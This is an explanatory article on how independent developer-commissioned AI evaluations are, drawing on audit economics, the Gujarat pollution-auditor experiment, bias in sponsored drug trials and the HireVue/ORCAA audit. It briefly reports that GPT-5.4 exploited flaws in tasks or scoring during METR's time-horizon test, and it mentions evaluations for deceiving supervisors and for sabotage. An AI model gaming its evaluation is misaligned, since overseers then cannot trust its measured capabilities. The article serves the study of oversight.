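# Independence of AI evaluations commissioned by developers

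## What a commissioned AI evaluation is and what independence means

In a commissioned AI evaluation, the company that built an AI system (the developer) selects an outside organisation (the evaluator), or gives it access, to test or review the system. The developer may or may not pay the evaluator. Most of these evaluations cover general-purpose models from a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most test for dangers: whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or deceive the people supervising it.

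The results usually reach the public through a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. Most of the evaluations in these cards are the developers' own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and classed 68% as internal. A long-standing complaint about the industry is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence told a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Outside evaluation is meant to fix this, but how well it does so depends heavily on the terms on which it is done.

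### How an outside evaluation comes about

The developer normally initiates the evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) collects the promises that developers make in their safety policies, and those promises are loosely worded. Anthropic's policy provides for testing by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible".

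*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. The company approaches an organisation with expertise in an area of risk, and the two agree on what it will examine. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets access to an early checkpoint, a saved version of an unreleased model. If the tests require it, OpenAI also provides a version without the usual safeguards or lets the evaluator read the model's intermediate reasoning. The evaluator runs its tests and writes them up. OpenAI then reviews the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy, approves it, and puts a summary in the system card. The evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published their own reports after such a review.

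The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this account sound stricter than the account itself. One requires written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models, along with the evaluator's own work based on them, as confidential. Another makes the terms of the contract confidential too. A milder clause exempts results from versions that OpenAI has released to everyone, which would seem to let an evaluator rerun its tests on the public model and publish the results. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these excerpts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators typically negotiate such contracts one by one and keep them secret, and that some system cards cite outside evaluators without naming them.

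### Tests, reviews and audits

"An outside group evaluated the model" can describe very different pieces of work.

In a model test, the evaluator gives the model tasks and scores what it does, which requires judgement. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI describes METR's test of GPT-5.4. The first pass gave a horizon of roughly 13 hours. People then read the successful runs and found that in some of them the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. When those runs no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The published figure therefore depended on someone being willing to check the runs, and on a judgement about what counts as cheating. It is not obvious which figure a developer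 would prefer, since a long horizon impresses customers but worries regulators.

In a review, the evaluator reads the developer's tests and reasoning and judges whether the conclusions follow, and may never use the model itself. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI gave outside assessors its methods and results. It took their recommendations over several weeks, adopted some, and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. A review like this can catch bad reasoning, but it is much less likely to reveal that the developer left out data.

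An audit is an assessment against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion on which other people are meant to rely. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims. AI has had few such audits, if any, because the criteria are missing. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted set in January 2026, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

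People call even limited reviews "audits". METR reviewed a document in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AI audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. "Evaluation" commonly covers both tests and reviews, but OpenAI's playbook reserves it for a single test and calls the broader judgement an "assessment". What the evaluator did is therefore a better guide than the label.

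It also helps to know what the developer wanted. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, assigns three purposes to outside assessment.

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun tests, examine their design, or trace the argument from results to safety claim. It might ask, for instance, whether a set of questions about laboratory protocols really captures the step that experts consider the bottleneck in making a biological weapon.
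- Robustness means testing the same safety claims by other methods, which the evaluator selects, or attacking the safeguards as a criminal would.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra hands, for example to design a test in a field where it has no specialists.

Supplementation is closer to consultancy than to scrutiny, as the Forum more or less concedes when it describes such work as "less about evaluating claims" about safety. When a system card credits a biosecurity group with helping to build a test, that help does not count as an outside check. Confirmation is a check, but it stays within the developer's framework, so it is poorly suited to finding a danger the framework ignores, whereas robustness work can find one. Even for robustness work, the Forum's idea of an outsider is generous, since it allows the developer's own staff to do open-ended assessments if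 they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues reject such internal teams as not independent enough to give credible assurance.

### Six questions about independence

According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what gets published and how people interpret it, whether they pay the evaluators or only invite them. The word "independent" covers all of these, but an evaluator can be independent in some respects and not others, so it is more useful to consider each separately.

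1. Who chooses the evaluator? A developer with a free choice can pick the group least likely to embarrass it. It can also ask for a review only when it expects a good one, a danger that Charnock and colleagues see wherever reviews happen case by case. Either way the published findings will look better than the full range of findings would have, even if every evaluator is honest. This is opinion shopping.

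2. Who pays? OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as free use of its models. Some decline it. No payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think that last condition necessary but not enough, since an evaluator may still believe that the next contract depends on a favourable finding. Refusing the money has its own difficulty. They estimate, very roughly, that even their lightest grade of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and someone has to find that sum.

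3. Who sets the scope? Scope covers the model version, the risks, the methods and the amount of effort. Small choices here can move results a long way. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator with the smaller budget would have reported, quite honestly, a weaker hacker. Developers do have a fair claim to some say, because they know how to get the best out of their models. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, for this reason. But a developer with a say over method can also steer an evaluator away from trouble.

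4. Who controls access? Most evaluators reach a model only through an interface that returns its answers. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to some of its systems and staff, see much more. The Forum's principle is to provide the minimum information necessary. Time is a form of access too, and Kalkar and colleagues mention "razor-thin" deadlines. More paper is not always the cure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none. What auditors need, in his view, is access to people.

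5. Who controls publication? Editorial control is the power to decide what the published report says. A redaction right is narrower: the developer may remove certain information, such as security details, before the report appears. The written approval in OpenAI's contract excerpts goes further than a redaction right. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, limit redaction to sensitive information, and have the evaluator state whether any cut matters to the conclusions. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, doubts that the line will hold. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

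6. What personal ties exist? Many of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and because several of those companies are private, a former employee cannot easily sell. Others may hope for a job there. Friendship counts as well, particularly for evaluators who spend months in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless advise against excluding everyone with a past connection, because too few experts would remain.

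The people quoted here have ties to the evaluation business. Staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Chowdhury's company also does evaluations. They stand to gain from rules that make outside evaluation compulsory. But some of their proposals would bind them first, such as a cooling-off period, a set time during which a person may not move between evaluator and developer.

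### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing has two legal definitions of independence. The US securities regulator, the SEC, explained both in the release that accompanied its auditor independence rule of 2000. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor judges objectively, whatever its ties. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so the SEC added a test of independence in appearance, which looks only at circumstances. Under this test, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. The test remains in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, has accountants apply a similar test, with a "reasonable and informed third party" in place of the investor.

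The appearance of independence is the more useful of the two tests in practice, because it lets an outsider object to an arrangement without having to show that anybody shaded a finding. Failing it does not prove bias, since an evaluator with compromising ties may still be scrupulous. Evaluators without such ties may also be careless or have other motives for slanting their results.

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money, so funding, the tie people look for first, can be misleading. A hypothetical five-person laboratory, for example, tests models for knowledge of chemical weapons and takes no money from developers. A foundation pays its staff because the laboratory sees models before release, which only three companies can arrange. In its latest test, the safeguards failed in 11 of 40 attempts. After reading the draft, the developer asks whether "in some attempts"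 might be fairer, given how artificial the prompts were. The developer makes no threat, but it has not yet said who will test its next model, due in four months, and if the laboratory loses early access, the foundation will have little reason to renew the grant. A firm paid by the developer would have less to fear from it if the firm had a right to publish and a three-year contract that the developer could not cancel.

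An outsider could see the laboratory's problem only if they knew about the grant, the access and the edit. The test of appearance assumes an informed observer, but AI contracts often prevent outsiders from learning such facts. As a remedy, *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that an evaluation report should identify the auditor and state the scope, the method, the resources available to the auditor, how the parties protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

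### Why developers choose their evaluators at all

One reason people accept evaluators picked by the developer is that few people can do the work. Testing a model for biological risk takes someone who understands both AI systems and biology, a combination the Forum calls rare. Chiodo would go further and have the audit team match the development team role for role.

The other reason is confidentiality. An evaluator who works only from public information misses a good deal, including models that a developer uses internally and never releases. But some of that information should stay private. A full account of how a model could assist a weapons programme would itself assist one, and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would be worth stealing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the difficulty that the developer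 has the information and the staff, but also the strongest motive to be lenient. An outside evaluator chosen by the developer is usually an improvement on the developer evaluating its own models.

These are good reasons to let in only a few vetted people, but the developer doesn't have to be the one who picks them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and federal examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Both groups see highly sensitive material, and both are sent by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do the same for AI on their own, since most struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology. They propose leaving the work mainly to private auditors under public oversight. Someone other than the developer could still choose those auditors, and developers choose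 their evaluators now mostly because nobody else has had that job so far.

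## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the economics of small firms

AI developers choose their own examiners, as other businesses do. A listed company hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts, and in many places a factory hires and pays the firm that measures its pollution. Economists have studied for decades when outsiders can trust such a check, and one influential answer is that it depends on the auditor's size.

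### What a large firm has to lose

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because they have more to lose. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. A new auditor has to learn the client's books, and firms competing for the contract bid less than the first year will cost them. They expect to earn the money back later, when they can do the work more cheaply than a newcomer and charge more than it costs them. That later profit lasts only as long as the client stays, so a client can put pressure on its auditor by threatening to leave. But an auditor with many clients earns such profits from many of them, and it could lose them all if people discovered that it had distorted a report to please one client. DeAngelo called the total of these profits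 a "collateral bond" against cheating.

A simplified version shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an evaluator has *n* equally valuable clients, and one of them has a system that deserves a bad report. If the evaluator writes an honest report, it loses that client. If it softens the report, it has a probability *p* of getting caught and losing all *n* clients, and otherwise loses none. It then loses *p* × *n* clients on average, so softening the report is more profitable than honesty whenever *p* is below 1/*n*.

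The chance of getting caught must exceed 50% to deter an evaluator with two clients from shading its findings, but only 2.5% to deter one with forty. A 10% chance would therefore keep the larger firm honest but not the smaller one. An evaluator with a single client has no other clients to lose, so it profits from shading unless detection is certain.

This is discouraging for AI, where many evaluators are small and growth would help them less than it helps accounting firms. An accounting firm can add thousands of clients, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. An evaluator might be unable to find more than five such clients, and with five it would still gain from shading its results whenever the risk of detection was below 20%.

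### How well the argument holds up

Some of the example's assumptions are too pessimistic. An honest bad report does not always lose the client, and if the client leaves only one time in five, the threshold for a two-client evaluator drops from 50% to 10%. Auditors do respond to the risk of losing business, though. *Contagious Deregulation* examines a reform that relaxed the audit rules for smaller grants. Auditors lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients each on average and competed harder for those who remained. They then issued fewer negative audits of larger grants, which the reform did not cover. An auditor's leniency seems to depend on how badly it needs the work as well as on how many clients it has.

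An auditor caught doing poor work does not automatically lose its business, but it can lose most of it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and publishes findings. Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin told the trade publication Compliance Week that after a bad inspection, small firms generally lose their listed clients or leave the business. The clients tend to move to other small firms with no published criticism. These consequences depend on an inspector examining the firms and publishing what it finds. Larger firms tend to produce better audits, but the advantage seems to weaken where nobody is likely to notice a failure.

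Simunic and Stein had more basic objections. Nobody had shown that auditors face a significant learning curve, and the whole argument depends on one. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the quality of the audit vague. DeAngelo defined quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a problem and reports it. Fear of losing clients gives an auditor a reason to report the problems it finds, but it's less clear why it should make the auditor better at finding them. In AI evaluation, finding problems may well be harder than reporting them.

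Arthur Andersen had about as large a bond as an auditor could have. It was one of the biggest accounting firms in the world, and it audited Enron, an energy company that was the seventh-largest listed corporation in the United States when it failed in December 2001, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*. Investigators appointed by Enron's board concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in its audits. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) also mentions $5.7 million in fees connected with the partnerships under investigation. C. E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, dismissed the findings as a "self-review" designed to shift blame from the board. He was right that the board had commissioned the investigation, but Andersen still went out of business and 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to the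 Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

The firm thus suffered the full punishment in DeAngelo's argument, but the prospect of it had not been a sufficient deterrent. One failure cannot refute a claim about what large firms do on average, but it draws attention to the example's assumption that a firm decides as a single body. In practice, a local office runs the audit and signs the report. Francis (2000), with Kenneth Reynolds, gathered data on 6,747 American companies and the 499 local offices that audited them. The largest client of each of the five biggest firms accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales that the firm audited nationwide. The average client accounted for about 8% of the sales that its local office audited, and some offices had only one listed client. If a partner's pay depends on that client, the partner may face the incentives of a very small firm despite working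 in a very large one.

Reynolds and Francis nevertheless found no sign of leniency. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash, an office's most important clients were more likely than the others to get a warning that they might not survive the year. Reynolds and Francis favoured the explanation that a scandal over a big client does an auditor more damage. Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when the regulator was considering limits on the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, and wrote that he had found no evidence that dependence on fees made auditors less objective. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms. Enron collapsed about a year later. An average can be accurate and still miss a rare disaster, but the study was also limited more generally because Reynolds and Francis could see what the auditors reported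 and had no independent measure of what they should have reported.

The argument also applies to non-profit evaluators that need access, even though they often take no fees from developers, because they can lose a developer's cooperation just as a commercial auditor can lose a client. A good reputation with funders and fellow researchers can protect them. Suppose an evaluator works with three developers and values that reputation as much as access to seven more. If exposed, it would lose the equivalent of access to ten developers, so shading its findings to keep one would be worthwhile only if the risk of detection were below 10%. This protection works only if the funders care more about rigour than access, unlike the foundation behind the hypothetical five-person laboratory.

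### The Gujarat experiment

The result in every version of the example depends heavily on the chance that somebody catches a false report. In most audit markets nobody knows that chance, because nobody repeats the auditor's measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues repeated them in a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India. Their paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), provides the best evidence available on what happens when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor.

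Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The rules were fairly strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reporting. Even so, before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, because plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

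The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
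- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

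Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The researchers could then compare reported and measured pollution under both sets of rules.

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from the readings for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. The auditors had been writing down numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. They did this even for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

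Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Duflo and colleagues could test whether the reforms worked simply by attracting more honest auditors, because some audit firms, 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. A comparison that also used the backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but with far fewer readings, it was not statistically significant. The same firms therefore reported differently in the same season depending on whether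 the plant had hired them. This result matters most for judging evaluators elsewhere, because it means that an auditor's general character is a poor guide to a particular report.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations, so honest reports gave the dirtiest plants the most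 reason to clean up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by a factor of ten, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the factor was under one and a half.

### Which reform did the work

The Gujarat experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the effect, because every plant in that system got the whole package. It would be wrong to cite the experiment as proof that central payment, random assignment of auditors or spot checks work on their own. The new fee, which was nearly twice the going rate, is another possible cause.

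Pay linked to accuracy began a year after the other reforms, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay scheme started, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the pay scheme had an effect, but nobody randomised its timing, and anything else that changed for those plants between the two years could have contributed. The evidence on backchecks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a surprise check at a plant under the old system then reported more accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

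The researchers think each part depends on the others, and the earlier example helps to show why. If a plant cannot dismiss its auditor, the auditor no longer risks losing the client by reporting honestly. Backchecks raise the chance of getting caught, and that chance grows quickly with the number of visits. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a check, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of facing at least one. Without backchecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. Without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. If auditors were assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements.

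About 30% of the plants in each year filed no audit, although the main results hold after correcting for this. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors and backcheckers might eventually learn to collude. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

### Publishing only the passes

The auditors in Gujarat were dishonest, or at least lazy, but a developer can get a misleading report even from honest, diligent evaluators by opinion shopping, which means commissioning several evaluations and publishing only a favorable one. Suppose a system is unsafe, and each of three evaluators has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that all three correctly fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A developer that commissions all three and publishes only a pass will therefore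 publish a wrong one about 49% of the time.

It also makes a true pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose each evaluator passes a safe system 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the developer commissions one evaluation and publishes the result either way, a pass is four times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If it commissions three and publishes only a pass, a safe system gets at least one pass 99% of the time and an unsafe one 49%, so a published pass is only about twice as likely for the safe system. The published document would look the same in both cases, so a reader can't correct for the difference without knowing how many evaluations there were.

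The 49% figure holds only if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If all three use the same test, with the same blind spots, they will tend to pass or fail a system together, and the figure stays close to 20%. Shopping for an evaluator therefore works best where methods vary a lot, as they do in AI. A developer can also benefit without commissioning three reports, by asking around about which evaluators are strict, roughly as plants in Gujarat could.

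Research on medicines offers the best evidence of how much this sort of selection matters. Manufacturers pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and most of the researchers are presumably honest. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The four papers available on harmful side effects were too few to settle anything. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy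 and low for conclusions.

Reviewers of medical trials use standard checklists to check for signs of bias, such as poor randomisation, but these did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most items and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often.

Raw comparisons like these can mislead because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do this and also choose weaker comparison drugs. To remove both effects, she compared trials in which different sponsors had tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other. Wyeth, for example, paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor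 came out ahead in twelve of them, compared with only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement.

Most of that difference came from which trials were published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the effect of sponsorship shrank, and the features of trial design that she could observe (dosage, length, the kind of patients enrolled) explained little of it. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials registered in advance. Other norms in medicine changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

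The bias is probably smaller in medicine as a whole. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues compare trials of similar treatments within the same reviews in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. They report a preliminary ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which means that commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit by about 10% on that scale. Dismissing every sponsored trial would discard a lot of good evidence.

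### How much of this carries over to AI

The 29% figure does not carry over to AI evaluations, because it describes a market in which some auditors sold certificates for less than the cost of the work, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators commonly invent their results. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. But they believe the underlying conflict exists in every market where the audited party hires the auditor, and they knew of no audit market where it does not.

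The larger obstacle to applying Gujarat's approach to AI is that Gujarat had a cheap way to check an auditor's readings. An engineer could return to the same chimney a few days later and measure again with the same kind of equipment. Some AI results can be checked in a similar way. If an evaluator reports that a model answered a fixed set of questions correctly 70% of the time, a second team using the same model version, questions and budget should get about the same figure. The developer would have to keep that version available and give the second team access to it.

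But the conclusions that matter most are judgements, such as that a model would give little real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. No instrument measures that, and hopefully no real attempt will ever test it. Even scores leave a lot of room for judgement, as in METR's test of GPT-5.4. If a checker had arrived at a different time horizon, that would not have shown that anyone had skewed the result.

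Pollution readings are also noisy, since a plant's emissions change from day to day. The researchers in Gujarat compared more than 1,100 matched pairs of readings, enough to average out the noise and reveal the bias. AI has no comparable set of data, since outside evaluations are far fewer and test for many different things. Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be risky where accuracy can be judged only against another evaluator's opinion, because the bonus would go to whoever best predicts that opinion.

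A possible substitute is a theoretical scheme that Duflo and colleagues mention, in which the party paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, someone could train a hidden fault into a model, give the model to several evaluators, and see who finds it. This would test skill as well as honesty, whereas pollution backchecks hardly needed to test skill. It would only cover faults that people already know how to plant, and an evaluator that recognised the exercise might try harder than usual.

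Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and most of the plants were textile factories. If only two groups can competently test a model for biological risk, choosing between them at random adds little variety, though it would still stop the developer from dropping whichever was harsher last time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which seems right for AI too.

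Central payment looks easier to copy, but it would remove only part of the evaluator's dependence on the developer, who could still withhold the model even if it could not withhold the fee. Plants in Gujarat could not refuse an audit, at least in law, because a plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Any plan to have a public body assign AI evaluators would need a similar power to compel access to models. It would also need consequences for bad results, since the Gujarat plants cut their pollution mainly where they had reason to fear penalties.

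The drug evidence is closer to AI evaluation in some respects, because it involves skilled people who make difficult measurements, mostly in good faith, for a sponsor with a strong interest in the result. But the sponsor's interest is simpler in medicine, since a drug company always wants its drug to work, whereas an AI developer may want a model to look harmless in one test and powerful in another. AI evaluators and developers also have more freedom over what to measure and emphasise, because trials of a given type of drug use much the same outcome measures.

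Advance registration would be the easiest remedy to transfer to AI evaluation, because it does not require anyone to know the truth about a model. Before starting an evaluation, the evaluator would enter its name, the model and the question in a public list. If no report followed, outsiders could ask why. Developers would object that the list reveals unreleased products, but sealing each entry until the day of release would meet most of that concern. Without a list, reading the published reports closely offers little protection, because every report in the three-evaluator example could have had faultless methods.

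## HireVue and ORCAA: a small audit firm cited in a press release

Companies were quoting hired evaluators in their publicity well before anyone tested a frontier model. HireVue sells software that interviews job applicants and scores their answers. On 12 January 2021 it announced that O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) had audited its algorithms for bias. ORCAA was a small consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* had made her one of the best-known critics of algorithms that make decisions about people.

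HireVue had reason to want good news. Some of its software scored applicants partly on their facial movements, which a HireVue executive said in 2019 could account for 10% to 30% of a score, according to VentureBeat. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. In the same press release, HireVue announced that it had left visual analysis out of new assessments since early 2020. It said better language analysis had made the images nearly worthless for prediction. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that bad press had also contributed to the decision.

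### The announcement and the report

On questions of fairness and bias, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". HireVue added the bracketed word. The sentence in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) begins "The assessments" and refers to a single product, a ready-made test for people early in their careers. Applicants answer questions on a webcam and play psychological games, and the software scores them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the case ORCAA considered, the highest-ranked applicants were interviewed, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

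| | HireVue's announcement | ORCAA's report |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "HireVue's AI Algorithms" in the heading, one early-career assessment in the text | Ready-made early-career assessments only, with custom ones excluded |
| How typical it was | "a representative use case" | "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" |
| Method | No description | Interviews and a reading of HireVue's documents |
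| Limits | No mention | "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" |

ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. In April and May 2020 it interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the software might fail. It then worked with HireVue to rank their concerns. ORCAA also read the company's accounts of its own testing and drew up lists of things to fix. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, pointed out in its *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models.

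Talking to people did turn up at least one real problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA did not report whether the candidates got better or worse scores as a result.

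Interviews and company documents can't show how the software treats different groups, but ORCAA still concluded that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies with the major legal fair-hiring standard" on race, ethnicity, gender and age. It also stated, without any figures, that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would give, and it accepted HireVue's word on which fixes the company had made. Some of the overreach that critics blamed on the press release was therefore already in the report.

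The public could get the report only from HireVue, which made readers agree not to share it. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), the announcement on ORCAA's own website, sent readers to HireVue for the download. Neither the announcement nor the report disclosed the fee or the contract. HireVue did disclose that the two companies would keep working together after the audit to improve HireVue's products.

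### Engler's criticism and the replies

Within weeks of the announcement, Engler (2021) argued in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Fast Company) that HireVue had used a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that the audit had cleared all its assessments. He wanted to quote the report to show how it differed from the announcement, but the download agreement prevented him. He concluded that HireVue was more interested in good press than in examining itself.

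Parker told VentureBeat that HireVue had not mischaracterised the audit and that he was proud of the outcome. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue pointed out that anyone could obtain the report and that the press release had specified the scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in the same article that HireVue had been open to a broader audit but ORCAA had asked to focus on one use. She also said that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access.

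This defence is partly convincing. A careful reader of the press release could tell that ORCAA had looked at one assessment. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations, but ORCAA's report describes no such proposal, only a request that HireVue choose a "challenging" case. The word "representative" is harder to defend, because ORCAA had expressly declined to vouch that the assessment was representative.

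O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not discuss the audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that complaints about the release of the results reflected the lack of legal standards. He had a point, but the public still did not have ORCAA's view of whether HireVue had quoted it fairly.

### How the credibility passed to HireVue

O'Neil's name was the most valuable part of the announcement because she had built her reputation on exposing harmful algorithms, and people could reasonably assume she would not approve a bad one for money. HireVue named her and described the audit as the work of "her team".

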